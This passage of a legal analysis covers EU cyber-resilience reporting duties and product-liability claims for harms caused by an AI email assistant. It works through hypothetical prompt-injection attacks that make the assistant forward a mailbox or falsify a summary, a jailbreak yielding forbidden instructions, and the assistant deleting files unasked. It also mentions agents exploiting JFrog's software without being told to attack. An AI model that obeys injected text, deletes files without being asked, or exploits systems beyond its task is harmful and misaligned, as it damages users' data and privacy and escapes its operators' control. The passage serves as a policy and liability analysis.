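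1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification that includes what it has done and what users can do.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

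It also has to tell the affected users, and if it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them. Guan worried that users of vulnerable agents would never hear about the flaws he had found. This duty would help them, but only after someone had attacked a real victim. A researcher who demonstrates report A on a test account isn't a malicious actor and has the owner's permission, so the demonstration alone doesn't count as exploitation.

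Once a real attack has happened, the bounty's exclusions don't affect whether the manufacturer must report the flaw under the regulation. The duty applies whatever technique the attacker used and however often it works. An injection that succeeds on 20% of attempts, and so misses OpenAI's threshold, becomes reportable once an attacker has used it to rob one user. Known issues aren't exempt either. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that knew of a vulnerability before September 11 still has to report it if it learns of active exploitation after that date.

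Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting period. A company could therefore learn of an exploited vulnerability through a bounty report that its triage team closed as Informative. The company has some room for delay, because the European Commission counts a manufacturer as aware only after an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the new reporting platform doesn't record when that happened, so companies need to keep their own evidence.

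The largest gap is in hosted services. The Commission's nonbinding guidance of July 2026 treats software that runs remotely for users as usually outside the regulation, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The regulation probably wouldn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. If the email company supplies an app that people install, the regulation also covers the company's own servers to the extent that the app needs them. It probably doesn't cover a rented model on another company's servers, because it excludes cloud services that someone other than the manufacturer designed and is responsible for. Hosted products also leave few CVE records, so the public may not learn about these flaws through either the regulation or CVE. A separate EU directive on network security covers medium-sized and large cloud providers.

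The term "malicious actor" may also be hard to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's Artifactory software, though nobody had told them to attack anything. If that happened again now, JFrog would have to decide whether an AI agent with no human attacker behind it counts as a malicious actor. The category of severe incidents avoids this problem. A manufacturer must state in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that an incident can be severe without one.

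### What manufacturers will owe from December 2027

From December 2027, the European Union will require manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure policy and handle the vulnerabilities reported to them. They will also need a contact point that doesn't limit users to automated tools. They won't have to pay for reports, but it will be harder for them to treat a vulnerability as closed just because a bounty excludes it.

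The regulation also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to both report it to the component's maker and deal with it in its own product. If the connector in the example were at fault, the email company couldn't comply just by forwarding the report. A model that the email company installed as part of its product would probably count as a component too, but it is less clear whether a rented model would.

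The Commission's view of residual risk is close to the NCSC's. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance, manufacturers can't eliminate cybersecurity risk, but they may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the remaining risk. They have to judge this by what the regulation requires, not by their own tolerance for risk or the cost of a safeguard. If the available measures aren't enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. An email company that couldn't make automatic approval safe enough might have to remove it. The NCSC offers this as engineering advice, but in the EU it will be part of a legal duty, as the Commission reads it.

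### Who has to compensate the victim?

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for certain harm even if they weren't careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

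The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each EU country must first write them into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists three countries that had done so and twelve with draft laws, in a count made after Croatia adopted its law in July 2026. An assistant already on sale stays under the 1985 rules unless the company substantially modifies it. Replacing the underlying model might be such a modification if it created new risks.

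Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example. But it provides compensation only for death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work.

Report D fits this list best. The preamble gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example. If the files were family photographs, the user could claim the cost of recovering them, though a free backup would leave no cost to claim. Files that the user also needed for work wouldn't count.

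The user in report D would have trouble reproducing the deletion, which could be enough for a bounty program to reject the report. Courts can deal with this problem in several ways. Once a claim is plausible, they can order the company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it doesn't comply. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

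The company's best defense is probably that nobody is entitled to expect a language model never to make mistakes. Courts will have to decide how far that defense extends. The preamble favors the user. It states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be almost impossible to argue about behavior it had publicly listed as a "known issue."

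### How liability passes along the chain

The directive lets the victim in the four-party example claim compensation before the companies have settled their shares. If both the assistant and the model inside it are defective, the user can demand full compensation from either the email company or the model's developer. The company that pays can try to recover some of the money from the other. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the victim.

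The European Union treats digital services that a product needs in order to work as part of that product, so a rented model can count as part of the assistant. But the model's developer isn't liable if it proves that the fault came from the design of the larger product. This legal defense is close to NVIDIA's argument. If the model chose the wrong files but the email company had let it delete anything without asking, the developer could blame that decision. The email company would still be liable to the user.

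Liability for a defective connector depends on who added it. If the email company supplied the connector or agreed to its inclusion, both the email company and the connector's maker are liable for its defects. If the user found the connector elsewhere and the email company only made it technically possible to add, the email company may not be liable. The user would then have to claim against the connector's maker, which might be a much smaller company.

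A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. The email company might argue that turning on automatic approval was such a fault. This argument seems weak if the company recommended the setting as a convenience without making the danger clear, but stronger if the user ignored a specific warning about irreplaceable files. A stranger's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes, so if an attacker's hidden text had caused the deletion, the company couldn't subtract the attacker's share.

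### Reports A to D under the two EU laws

The table assumes that the email company sells an installed app in the EU after December 9, 2026, and that each report describes something that happened to a real person. Its answers are inferences because courts have not yet applied the new liability rules.

| Report | Must anyone notify the authorities? | Can the victim claim under the liability directive? |
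|---|---|---|
| A: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant forward the mailbox | Yes, the email company | Not for the theft itself |
| B: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant give a false summary | Possibly, the email company | Only if the summary led to injury or another listed kind of damage |
| C: the user obtains forbidden instructions | Probably not | Perhaps, if someone used them to injure a third person |
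| D: the assistant deletes files unasked | Possibly, the email company, as a severe incident | Yes, for private files that the user can't restore for free |

The liability column nearly reverses the order in which bounties value these reports. Report A describes the attack that programs most readily accept, but the directive doesn't provide compensation for a breach of privacy alone. The user would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact. Report D fits almost no bounty but supports the clearest liability claim.

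Report B could be reportable because the definition of an exploited vulnerability sets no minimum for harm. The email company could object, as it might to a bounty claim, that a misleading sentence isn't a cybersecurity matter. If the user paid a criminal because of the summary, the directive wouldn't cover the lost money, because it would be a purely economic loss. If the summary reversed a doctor's instructions and the user fell ill, the user might have a claim.

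The injured person in report C needn't have been a customer, but they would have to show that the assistant was defective and that its answer contributed to an attack the criminal might have managed anyway. A claim based on a jailbreak that revealed only what a search engine offers would probably fail on the second point. Bounties and severity scales discount such jailbreaks for the same reason.

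### Laws for the largest models

Two other laws place reporting duties on developers of the most capable models, so in the example they would apply to the model's developer and not to the email company. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these developers to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the developer might have to consider whether report A qualifies if the same attack emptied thousands of mailboxes. A single false summary or a few lost files would be very unlikely to qualify.

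California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, has a narrower list of critical safety incidents. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. None of the four reports comes close to qualifying. Even the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on some other ground. California is suing OpenAI over that attack, but no court has ruled on its claims yet.
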